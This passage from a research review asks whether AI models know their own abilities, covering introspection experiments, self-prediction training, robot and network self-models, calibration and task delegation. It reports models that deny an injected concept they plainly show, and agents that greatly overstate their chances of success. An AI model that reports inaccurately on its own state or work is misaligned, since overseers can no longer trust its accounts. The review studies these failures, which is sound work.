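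The 20% figure comes from the best-performing injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. If the injection was too weak, the model did not detect it, and if it was too strong, the concept dominated the response. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything while the concept plainly affected its words. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

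Lindsey also cautions that nobody injects concepts into a model during ordinary use, that the mechanism might be shallow and specialised, and that much of what a model says about how the injected thought "feels" may be invented. The experiment is still the best evidence here that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but a one-in-five success rate at noticing an injected concept is weak evidence about whether a model could notice that its own plan was going wrong.

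In another experiment, closer to ordinary work, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that point, it tended to accept the word as its own. The model therefore seems to check what it wrote against its earlier internal state, which could help an agent catch its own mistakes.

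### Can training improve it?

Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward three small models for correctly predicting their own behaviour. Training on a mixture of question types raised each model's average skill on held-out material, from −0.007 to +0.092 for Llama-3.1-8B, from +0.080 to +0.127 for GPT-OSS-20B and from +0.108 to +0.120 for Qwen3-8B.

Much of this improvement came from better formatting. The reward included a bonus for readable answers, and early in training some models ran out of space before answering. The researchers estimate that better predictions account for 88% of Qwen's improvement in raw score but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's. If we again set aside the two question types with a baseline of zero, each trained model's average skill on the remaining seven is within 0.002 of zero, which means training had brought the models up to the level of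 a guess that ignores the details.

Training on one type of question often helped with others, but not always. Training models on a different task, predicting how a judge would rate their conduct in a long conversation, raised Llama's and GPT-OSS's scores on the main benchmark but lowered Qwen's.

Zeng and colleagues tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge exam, to check that they had not forgotten what they knew. Llama's score rose from 44.3% to 46.9%, while Qwen's fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and GPT-OSS's from 73.6% to 68.5%. We can't conclude much more from these results, because any narrow training might lower scores by a few points, and there was no comparison group with equal training on something unrelated. Still, they give no sign that learning to predict itself makes a language model generally more capable. In pilot studies, the researchers also used models' self-reports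 to improve prompts and to help auditors find flaws, but the benefits were small and depended on the setting.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own answers to questions about their attitudes and behaviour. Each model had to predict how much a question's wording affected it, measured as how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". All four improved greatly. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to at least 0.74, whether the researchers used its behaviour from before or after the training. But the training also changed how the models responded to wording, about five times as much in Llama as in Gemma-4-31B. A developer who trained a model on its record would then have to measure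 its behaviour again, and perhaps retrain it on the new record.

The trained models became somewhat better at predicting their own discrimination, but they did not improve consistently on the other evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models in the style of Binder and colleagues, and the training worked as reported. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 46% to 74%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34% to 70%. But when the same models described their general tendencies, the correlation between those descriptions and their behaviour hardly changed for Llama (0.18 to 0.19) and rose only a little for Qwen (0.13 to 0.20).

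The researchers offer a possible explanation. When a model is about to answer a question, its network is already computing the answer, so training only has to connect that computation to a report. No single computation represents how often the model gives in to users across a hundred conversations, so the model would have to learn this as a separate fact from an outside source.

### Has self-knowledge kept pace with general ability?

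The evidence suggests that self-knowledge has not improved as models have become more capable, though it is too thin to rule out slow progress. Blandfort and Pawar found that the self-descriptions of frontier models were only 0.02 better, in correlation, than those of smaller models, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17. Across all twelve model settings, the more capable ones tended to describe themselves better, but chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about one time in eight. The frontier models improved more clearly in their understanding of AI assistants in general. The two most capable models Lindsey tested were the best at detecting injected concepts, which suggests that self-knowledge does improve with capability, but among the rest there was no strong relation between capability and success. His results also varied with post-training, so some of the difference may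 reflect how willing a model is to report on itself.

There is a reason to expect models' knowledge of themselves to lag behind their knowledge of the world. Each new model can learn chemistry from the same books, but nobody can have written about a new model before it exists, and facts about its habits may stop being true at the next round of training. This is compatible with Cotra's argument that training pushes models towards self-knowledge. If a model gets nearly as much reward with a general picture of AI assistants as with an accurate picture of itself, training will do little to give it the accurate one.

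For ordinary tasks, an agent may often need only general knowledge of what models can do, for example to hand over a job that most models fail at. It is more likely to make mistakes where it differs from other models, such as after an update has weakened one of its skills, and current models describe themselves least reliably in those cases.

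## Does learning to predict itself make a system better at its task?

Robotics offers the clearest case in which a self-model helps with an ordinary task. A robot that has just lost part of a leg can't use general knowledge about robots of its design to walk, because that knowledge no longer applies to it. An agent whose skills have changed in an update has much the same problem. Researchers have since looked for a similar benefit in networks that model their own parts, attention, internal activity or attempts at mathematics problems.

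### A robot that works out its own body

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, working at Cornell University, described a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. The robot did not know at the start how its parts fitted together. It worked this out as follows:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
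2. Its software generates 15 candidate models of the body, each a simulated arrangement of limbs, and adjusts them to reproduce the recorded tilts.
3. The software looks for the movement on which the candidates disagree most, since a movement for which they all predict the same tilt would teach it nothing.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software uses the result to improve the candidates.
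5. After 16 movements, the software takes the best model and searches in simulation for a way of walking, which the robot then tries.

When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot repeated the process, starting from its old model and adjusting only the limb lengths. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the robot's estimate was off by 2.2 cm on average. This was accurate enough to produce a new gait that moved the robot forward again.

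Two comparison versions made the same number of movements but chose them at random, and their estimates were wrong by 5.6 and 4.6 cm. Before the damage, the robot that chose its movements found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the others. All three versions built a self-model, so these comparisons show the value of choosing informative experiments, but not of having a self-model. For walking, the researchers compared gaits designed on the self-model only with random movements, which are a weak baseline. They also used the most promising model from the 30 runs.

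The better argument for the self-model is that it reduces the number of physical trials a robot needs. A damaged robot can learn to limp by trial and error, but the researchers estimated that this would take hundreds or thousands of attempts on the real machine. Their robot made 16 movements after the damage and did the rest of its learning in about 300,000 simulations. Bongard had planetary rovers in mind, and told Scientific American that a robot experimenting freely "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

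The robot used information about itself to regain an ability. A perfect model of an undamaged twin would have given it the wrong leg length. This also fits the good regulator theorem, because a leg can break, whereas the delivery robot's wheelbase never changed.

Bongard and his colleagues limited the search to flat arrangements of eight limbs and used the result for only one behaviour. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), a review of later work, reports that other researchers developed body models that were not specific to one task, and visual models of a robot's shape, without writing out the body's geometry by hand. A robot could use such a model for a new task without learning about its body again.

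### A network that experiments on its own parts

Tomaszewski applies the robot's method to a neural network. Software disables parts of the network, measures how much the output changes, and trains a predictor to forecast the effect of disabling other parts.

The main test used a small artificial network with 24 components, whose roles were known to the experimenter but hidden from the learner. Some components backed each other up, so that disabling either did little and disabling both did a lot. If C is the change in the network's output, the interaction between components i and j is

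J(i, j) = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

If disabling either component alone changes the output by 0.01 and disabling both changes it by 0.30, J is 0.28, which indicates that the two back each other up.

The learner disabled each component once, then 56 pairs of components. In each of nine decisions, it then chose one of six untested pairs to disable, aiming to do the least damage. Regret is zero for the best available choice and one for the worst.

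| Basis for the choice | Average regret | Decisions involving backups | Decisions involving ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.383 | – | – |
| Adding the two components' separate effects | 0.286 | 0.329 | 0.006 |
| Learned self-model | 0.261 | 0.012 | 0.211 |

A third group of decisions involved components that work only in combination, and both methods did badly on these.

Tomaszewski also ran a control that most experiments in this area lack. The learner received the same measurements for the 56 pairs, but matched to the wrong pairs. Its average prediction error rose from 0.014 to 0.074, so the predictor had depended on facts about this particular network.

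Using the self-model was clearly better than ignoring it, but it did not significantly beat simple addition. Simple addition also uses self-knowledge, because it relies on a record of what happened when each part was off, and any engineer could keep such a record. The learned predictor is also a separate program, so the network being studied learned nothing from the experiments.

In a more practical test, the predictor chose repairs that would help image-recognition networks withstand damage. On pictures of clothing, its choices left damaged networks 0.55 percentage points more accurate than choosing among repairs tried directly, with an equal number of trials. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the advantage was 0.03 points, with a margin of error from −0.31 to +0.37. The predictor did 4.4 points worse than dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network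 during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them.

### Agents that model their own attention

Attention in a neural network gives some parts of the input more influence than others. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have proposed that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, which helps it control its attention and understand what other people are attending to. Several groups have built artificial agents with a similar model.

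Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, summarise earlier work on models of attention as showing modest gains for agents that work alone and great gains for agents that cooperate. The original results differ from this summary. For the cooperative gains they cite Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), who describe their own results in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* as preliminary and the advantage as "marginal". Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Wilterson and Graziano, in which a simple model of attention greatly improved the performance of an agent working alone.

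Liu and colleagues compared five ways of connecting an agent's attention to a second network, only one of which amounted to an attention schema, a model of the agent's own attention. Agents with a schema scored best in two games, one in which a team had to keep ghosts out of view and one in which two agents cleaned a maze, though the researchers published these results as charts, without exact figures. When they varied the design, the best versions used the self-model either to switch off parts of the agent's attention or to inform its choice of action. A version that predicted its attention but did not use the prediction to control anything was not among the best, so any benefit probably came from using the self-model.

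In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained networks to sort images into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had to predict their own attention, a task that counted for 5% of the training objective. This made no significant difference to their accuracy at sorting images (p = 0.73).

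The researchers then gave some of the networks a different task, which was to judge whether a record of another network's attention was genuine or scrambled. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Observed network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Observed network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the observed network an attention schema helped by 18 to 26 percentage points, compared with 2 to 10 for giving one to the judge. Farrell and colleagues conclude that a network that models its own attention becomes easier for others to interpret.

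The larger effect may have a simpler explanation. Only the networks with a schema had a component that set some of their attention scores to zero, and their records included these zeros. If the zeros formed a pattern, scrambling would break it up, and a judge could notice this even if the observed network had never learned to predict itself. A schema gave no general advantage in learning a second image task, but this doesn't rule out the explanation. A network that could switch off some of its attention without predicting it would be a better comparison.

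In their last experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn, both chose pixels without knowing the other's choice, and they shared a reward of

R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels).

Under this rule, colouring 40 new pixels scores 20 points if the two networks choose no pixels in common, but only about 7 if they choose one in common. Pairs in which both networks had a schema scored 2.04 on average, about 16% more than the 1.76 for pairs without a schema. Mixed pairs averaged 1.91.

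In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more pixels as training went on, while its partner, which had one, remained cautious. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema mainly made a network more predictable to its partner. If so, self-modelling can improve a team's performance without making the network itself any more skilled, and it would be a disadvantage against an opponent.

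### Predicting internal activity

Premakumar and colleagues tested whether self-prediction makes a network simpler, which might explain such effects. They trained networks on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), sorting small photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10) and telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones (IMDB). Each network produced its usual answer and also a prediction of the activity in one or more of its inner layers. Training minimised

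L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n)(â − a)²,

where L_c is the error on the main task, a is the actual activity of n artificial neurons, â is the predicted activity, and the squared term adds up the errors over all n. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each part counts.

The researchers measured complexity in two ways, after removing the self-prediction outputs so that the networks had the same structure. One measure was the spread of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means many weights are close to zero and have little effect. The other was the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many weights effectively matter. It is low when many weights could change without increasing the network's errors.

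Self-modelling reduced both measures on all three tasks, and the threshold generally fell further as w_s rose. On MNIST, accuracy hardly changed in most networks, which is unsurprising because the ordinary networks already scored close to 100%. Accuracy did not improve on CIFAR-10 either, although there was more room for improvement. On the film reviews, self-modelling improved accuracy slightly.

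The small MNIST networks with 64 or 128 neurons in the inner layer failed to learn the digits properly when w_s was 20 or 50. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-prediction had become important enough to interfere with the main task.

### Is the network just making its activity dull?

The predicted activity â and the actual activity a both depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the prediction error by improving the prediction or by changing the activity. Suppose an artificial neuron has an activity of 0 for half of the images and 1 for the other half. A self-model that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. If the network scales the activities down to 0 and 0.1, a self-model that always predicts 0.05 has a squared error of 0.0025. The error has fallen by 99%, but the self-model is no better at predicting which of the two activities will occur.

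Early in training, this may be the easiest way to improve. If the predictions start near zero, the extra term is roughly (w_s/n)a², which is just a penalty on activity. Engineers use similar penalties to discourage needless complexity, a practice called regularisation, and don't regard them as a form of self-knowledge.

The results count against the crudest version of this objection. If the networks had only turned down their activity and multiplied it back up in the final layer, the weights in that layer would have spread out, but their distribution narrowed. Most networks also still classified well, so their activity must have distinguished one image from another. That activity could have varied less, however, making the answers less confident but still correct. Premakumar and colleagues measured the networks' weights and accuracy but not how much their activity varied. The small networks'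 failure is also what we would expect if the objection were right, because a network that responds identically to every digit is perfectly predictable but cannot tell the digits apart.

The MNIST networks have another weakness as a test of self-modelling. Their self-prediction outputs directly receive the inner-layer activity they have to predict, so they could succeed by copying it.

Dividing the prediction error by the variance of the activity is one way to stop a network from scoring well just by making its activity less varied. A self-model that always predicts the average then scores 1, however little the activity varies. A fuller test would compare self-prediction with a direct penalty on activity, and with predicting another network, whose activity the learner could not make less varied. The results show that self-prediction can simplify a network, but without these comparisons they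 give little reason to think that self-knowledge made it better at its task.

### Predicting attempts at mathematics problems

The largest gains come from a method for training language models. Kim, Jang and Yang (2026), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, call it MAPR. They add it to GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. With MAPR, each training step goes like this:

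1. The model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. In response to a separate prompt, the model makes eight predictions about its attempts without seeing them. Each prediction covers how often it will succeed, how long a correct solution will be, and which mathematical concepts ("notions") it will need.
3. The program compares the predictions with what happened in the 16 attempts and rewards the accurate ones.
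4. Training strengthens the successful solutions and the accurate predictions.

The reward for a prediction is the average of three scores. The difficulty score is

r = 0.01^|p − p̂|,

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded and p̂ is the predicted share. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is off by an eighth scores about 0.56. The length score is 1 if the predicted length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise. The notion score is the proportion of predicted concepts that appear in more correct solutions than incorrect ones, not counting concepts mentioned in the problem.

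This design largely avoids the problem of dull activity because it rewards the model's solutions only for being correct. The model therefore gains nothing directly by making them more predictable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, with and without MAPR, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

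| Model | GRPO | GRPO with MAPR | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 7.0 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 55.7% | 4.5 | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.8% | 60.6% | 3.8 | 6.6% |

Kim and colleagues report a 13.04% relative gain for the 4B model, which does not match their published averages. Relative gains also make some results look larger than they are. The reported 83.18% improvement on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, is a rise from 11.8% to 21.6%, or about three more problems solved.

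This is a gain in ability, in the sense used for the payroll agent. The models only had to solve problems in the tests, so any improvement had to come from changes to their weights. The models trained with MAPR also did better when they had eight attempts at each problem and needed to succeed only once. The 4B model's score on this measure rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, so it was not just becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes.

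Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. The predictions made up 15.5% of the text the models generated in training, and MAPR stayed ahead when the researchers compared the methods after equal training time. But this comparison does not show that the predictions had to be about the model itself to help. When Zeng and colleagues trained models only to predict their own behaviour, two of the three did worse on a general exam.

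### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge?

The three predictions involve different amounts of self-knowledge. How often a model will succeed is a fact about the model, but it depends heavily on how hard the problem is for anyone. The length of its solutions partly reflects its own habits. Which concepts solve a problem is mostly a fact about mathematics, so a student who learns to recognize when a problem needs modular arithmetic has learned some mathematics.

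One of the experiments gives a rough idea of how much the concepts matter. Kim and colleagues took concepts predicted by the 8B model trained with MAPR and gave them as hints to the 8B model trained with GRPO alone. Averaging the results over the six test sets gives:

| 8B model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| GRPO with MAPR | 55.7% | 55.7% |

Hints alone closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. They did not change the MAPR model's average, probably because it already selected the right concepts without them. Most of the gain could therefore come from learning which methods suit which problems.

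This estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers chose hints with high notion scores, and calculating that score requires knowing which solutions were correct, so the hints may have carried some information about the answers. The model could also learn a little self-knowledge from the notion score. Suppose a geometry problem has one solution that uses coordinates and another that uses similar triangles, and the model makes fewer mistakes with coordinates. The score would then favour "coordinates" partly because the model is better at using them. The model that received the hints started from the same weights, so it would probably share this strength.

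The notion score is crude because it compares the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that mention a concept, rather than the proportions. If 12 of 16 solutions are correct and all 16 mention "equation", the word gets full marks because it appears in 12 correct solutions and only four incorrect ones. If only four solutions are correct, a concept that appears in all four and in six of the 12 incorrect ones gets nothing, although correct solutions are twice as likely to mention it.

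Kim and colleagues argue that better self-prediction directly improves performance. Comparing the model at different points in training, they found that accuracy rose more steeply with the prediction reward than with the number of training steps. A model trained with GRPO alone predicted success rates above 80% when its actual rate was much lower. With MAPR, the predictions became more realistic until about step 80, and accuracy rose quickly between steps 80 and 120.

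But the prediction reward also rises when the model gets better at mathematics. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, there is no correct solution to set the range of lengths, and no concept can appear in more correct solutions than incorrect ones. Two of the three scores are then zero, so a model that predicts its failure perfectly can earn at most a third of the full reward. If it starts solving the problem, it can earn the full reward. We would therefore expect accuracy and the prediction reward to rise together even if self-knowledge contributed nothing.

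Training the model with any one of the three scores alone worked less well overall than training it with all three. This suggests that the difficulty and length predictions add something beyond the concepts, but it doesn't show that those predictions must be about the model itself. Tomaszewski's control would help test this. A developer could reward the model for predicting another model's success rates and solution lengths, or for matching figures taken from the wrong problems.

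### How dependable is the gain?

A small change to the difficulty score removed most of the improvement in the 4B model. Replacing 0.01 in the formula with 0.005 lowers the score from 0.56 to 0.52 when a prediction is off by an eighth. With that change, the model's average fell from 49.5% to 43.7%, barely above the 42.5% it reached without MAPR. The 8B model's average hardly changed. It is unclear why so small a change would matter this much, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of the drop. The margins of error that Kim and colleagues report come from sampling each model's answers 32 times, so they don't include that variation.

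The gain was smaller over a stronger baseline, DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Adding MAPR to DAPO raised the 8B model's average from 53.3% to 55.9%, calculated from the individual test-set results, although the researchers report the second figure as 55.0%. On two models from other developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, MAPR added 1.8 and 1.6 points over four test sets. Nearly all of Llama's improvement came from one test set.

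The researchers also tested the 14B model outside mathematics. MAPR added 1.1 points in both logic and science and 0.6 in programming, compared with 3.8 in mathematics. One would expect this pattern if the training had mostly taught mathematical methods. A general improvement in self-knowledge might have carried over better, although the model had practised predicting itself only on mathematics problems.

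### Choosing what to practise on

A second version of the method uses self-knowledge more directly, to avoid problems that the model always solves or always fails. DAPO identifies such problems only after generating all the attempts, which it then discards. After 80 steps of ordinary MAPR training, Kim and colleagues have the model make its predictions before it attempts a problem. If the predictions agree that it will always succeed or always fail, the program skips the problem. It also stops any attempt that runs well beyond the predicted length, since overlong attempts are usually wrong.

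With these shortcuts the model reached the baseline's performance 1.28 times as fast, but it was slightly less accurate than with full MAPR. The speedup is an example of better decisions during training, with the model spending its time on problems it can learn from.

It is less clear how accurate the predictions need to be. In one set of experiments, starting the shortcuts before step 80 slightly lowered accuracy. But the 14B model averaged 45.9% on three test sets when the shortcuts applied from the beginning and 45.7% when they began at step 80, so 80 steps of practice at self-prediction made no visible difference for that model.

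A developer might also use similar models' results to skip problems that those models always solve or always fail. Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' exam results predicted a model's accuracy much better than its own forecast did. However, these results would gradually go out of date as the model learned, and they would not exist for new problems. Self-prediction would be most useful in those cases, if it kept up with the model's progress.

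## Does knowing what it can and cannot do lead a model to better decisions?

Models trained with MAPR used predictions about themselves to choose which problems to practise on. A working agent faces similar choices when it decides whether to accept a job, ask for help or submit its work. Choosing well requires no new skill, so these decisions are a good place to look for gains that come from self-knowledge alone. The size of the gains depends on how accurate the model's confidence is and how serious a mistake would be.

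### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model states its chance of success on four tasks before trying them:

| Task | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Success |
| B | 80% | Failure |
| C | 70% | Success |
| D | 60% | Failure |

The model is poorly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match its success rate. It states 75% confidence on average but succeeds half the time.

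Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Here there are four pairs of a success and a failure. A ranks above both failures, and C ranks above D but below B, so the success ranks higher in three of the four pairs and the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

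A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Subtracting 25 points from every estimate in the table would remove the average overconfidence, but the AUROC would stay at 0.75 because the order of the estimates wouldn't change. A model that estimated 50% for all four tasks would also be right on average, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates couldn't be used to choose which tasks to decline. A developer with a record of past results can correct general overconfidence by arithmetic, but poor discrimination is harder to fix because adjusting the estimates can't add information they don't contain.

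### What is it worth to decline a task?

Suppose an agent can do a share s of the tasks it receives. A success earns g dollars, a failure costs l dollars, and declining a task earns nothing. If the agent accepts a fraction a of the tasks it can do and a fraction b of those it can't, its average earnings per task are

V = s·a·g − (1 − s)·b·l.

With skill held fixed, s cannot change, so self-knowledge can only raise a or lower b. Perfect self-knowledge means a = 1 and b = 0, which earns s·g. An agent with no self-knowledge can do no better than to accept everything or decline everything, whichever earns more. The value of perfect self-knowledge is the difference:

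s·g − max(0, s·g − (1 − s)·l) = min(s·g, (1 − s)·l).

The value of perfect self-knowledge is the smaller of two amounts: what the agent could earn on the tasks it can do, and what it would lose on the tasks it can't. If an agent can do 95% of its tasks, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure, perfect self-knowledge adds only 5 cents per task. If each failure costs $20 instead, self-knowledge adds 95 cents per task, because an agent without it would do best to turn down all work.

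If an agent gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, self-knowledge is worth most when the agent can do half its tasks. A weaker agent has fewer tasks worth accepting, and a stronger one has fewer failures to avoid. If each failure loses $20 instead, self-knowledge is worth most when the agent can do about 95% of its tasks. Beyond that point, getting better at the same tasks makes self-knowledge less valuable. In practice, people tend to give better agents harder jobs with costlier failures, which can make self-knowledge more valuable again.

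### The contract game

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, turned this choice into a game in which a language model works as a software contractor. The model sees nine programming contracts, one at a time. It estimates its chance of success on each, then accepts or declines. It earns $1 for a correct program and loses $1 for an incorrect one. The model learns the result of each contract it accepts, and all earlier contracts stay in its context window.

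The researchers chose the contracts so that half were solvable, and ran 512 trials, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts. With s = 0.5 and a dollar at stake either way, the formula becomes

expected profit per contract = 0.5 × (a − b).

Accepting everything therefore earns nothing, as does declining everything or tossing a coin. Perfect self-knowledge earns 50 cents per contract.

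GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts. It kept predicting success too often, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as its failures accumulated, and by the fifth it was accepting about half, which is the ideal rate. Its profit rose, as did the profits of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. But Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, and the other models that became much more profitable improved theirs only slightly.

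This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, while profit also depends on the confidence threshold above which the model accepts a contract. Suppose a model is 95% confident about 80% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 80% confident about all the others. Its AUROC is 0.75. If its threshold is 70%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If a few failures make it raise the threshold to 90%, it earns 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 25 cents per contract offered, with the same AUROC. It would earn the same amount if it lowered every estimate by 15 points and kept the threshold at 70%.

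Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices closely followed a rule of this kind. Nearly all of a model's decisions were consistent with accepting contracts above a threshold of stated confidence, which could vary with the money it had made so far. The models were also risk-averse. A contractor who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%, but the models acted as if losing a dollar mattered more than gaining one. This caution partly offset their overconfidence, but it also meant that a modest fall in confidence could push many contracts below the threshold.

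The profitable models therefore learned to make better use of their existing ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. They needed some of this ability, because a model that declined half its contracts at random would earn nothing. The instructions to decline when unsure and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence may also have helped.

The game is weaker evidence about self-knowledge in particular. Its solvable contracts came from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved, and its unsolvable ones from 193 that every model had failed. The researchers adjusted the set slightly for two later models. A model could play perfectly by judging which tasks are hard for language models in general. The other 676 tasks in the collection, on which the models' results differed, would have better tested whether each model knew its own limits.

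### Do better models know their limits better?

In a simpler experiment, the same researchers asked models to predict their success on all 1,140 tasks without attempting them. They switched off extended reasoning because a model that could think privately might solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most had an AUROC above chance. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, though several of them discriminated better than most of the Claude models.

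Results from the contract game were also mixed. More capable models tended to learn more from their failures, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. General ability and self-knowledge improve together in some families of models, but developers can't assume that training for general ability will also improve self-knowledge.

The third experiment tested whether models estimate their chance of success more accurately as they work. Ten models attempted 499 software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and gave an estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, because their confidence grew quickly on the repairs that later succeeded. It then fell below its starting point as their confidence slowly grew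 on the failures too. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after their first tool call. For the other six, doing the task gave little help in judging whether they had done it properly.

### Agents that expected 77% and achieved 22%

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in newer models on harder repairs. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks, with an average of 107 changed lines each. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work, with access to the existing code, or afterwards, with access to the proposed repair. The second copy could read files but not run any code. In one version,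 they told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished repair did not help the reviewers, and may have made them slightly worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because an agent seemed unlikely to find the exact name of a setting. After the model read a tidy repair, its estimate rose to 82%, but the repair failed. With only 100 tasks, though, none of these differences in AUROC is statistically significant.

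Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates equally for good and bad repairs, so a developer could have done better by rescaling the original estimates. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for bad repairs than for good ones, which suggests that these reviewers were finding real faults.

The researchers also asked for estimates while the work was under way. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through. Its confidence fell slightly more on the successful repairs than on the failed ones, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, so the decline doesn't show that Claude recognised when it was in trouble. A rule that stopped work when confidence fell would have abandoned good repairs along with bad ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study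 of agents doing long research tasks, also concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure.

### Can a model learn when to hand over a task?

The agents in these experiments had no special training in judging themselves. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six small open models to choose between answering a question and delegating it to a stronger model. They worked as follows:

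1. The model attempts each question five times. In mathematics, the question counts as solvable if any attempt is correct. In science, where the questions are multiple-choice and guessing is easier, three must be correct.
2. Training teaches the model to choose "solve" or "delegate" before it attempts an answer.
3. The researchers test the trained model's ability again, and judge its choices against what it can do now.

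The last step matters because training can change the ability the model is supposed to assess. When the researchers trained models simply to copy the correct choice, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. A model that can no longer do arithmetic can be right to delegate everything, but that isn't an improvement.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model wrote out its reasoning, made a choice, and received a reward of +1 if the choice was correct and −1 if not. The researchers scored the choices with macro F1, which gives equal weight to "solve" and "delegate", so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common one. For Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. After training, the six models performed at about 101% of their original level in mathematics and 102%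 in science, so learning to judge their ability left that ability more or less unchanged.

The choices were still useful. The researchers let two of the small models pass mathematics questions to a much larger one, with these results:

| Who answers | Accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The small model answers everything | 60% | 69% |
| It delegates at random, equally often | 65% | 72% |
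| It delegates according to its trained judgement | 73% | 80% |
| The large model answers everything | 86% | 86% |

Most of the improvement over having the small model answer everything came from delegating the right questions, since random delegation added only 3 to 5 points. As with the payroll agent that left fault C for an engineer, the system answered more questions correctly even though the small model had learned no new mathematics. Delegating everything would be better still if using the large model cost nothing.

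### Is it knowledge of the model or of the task?

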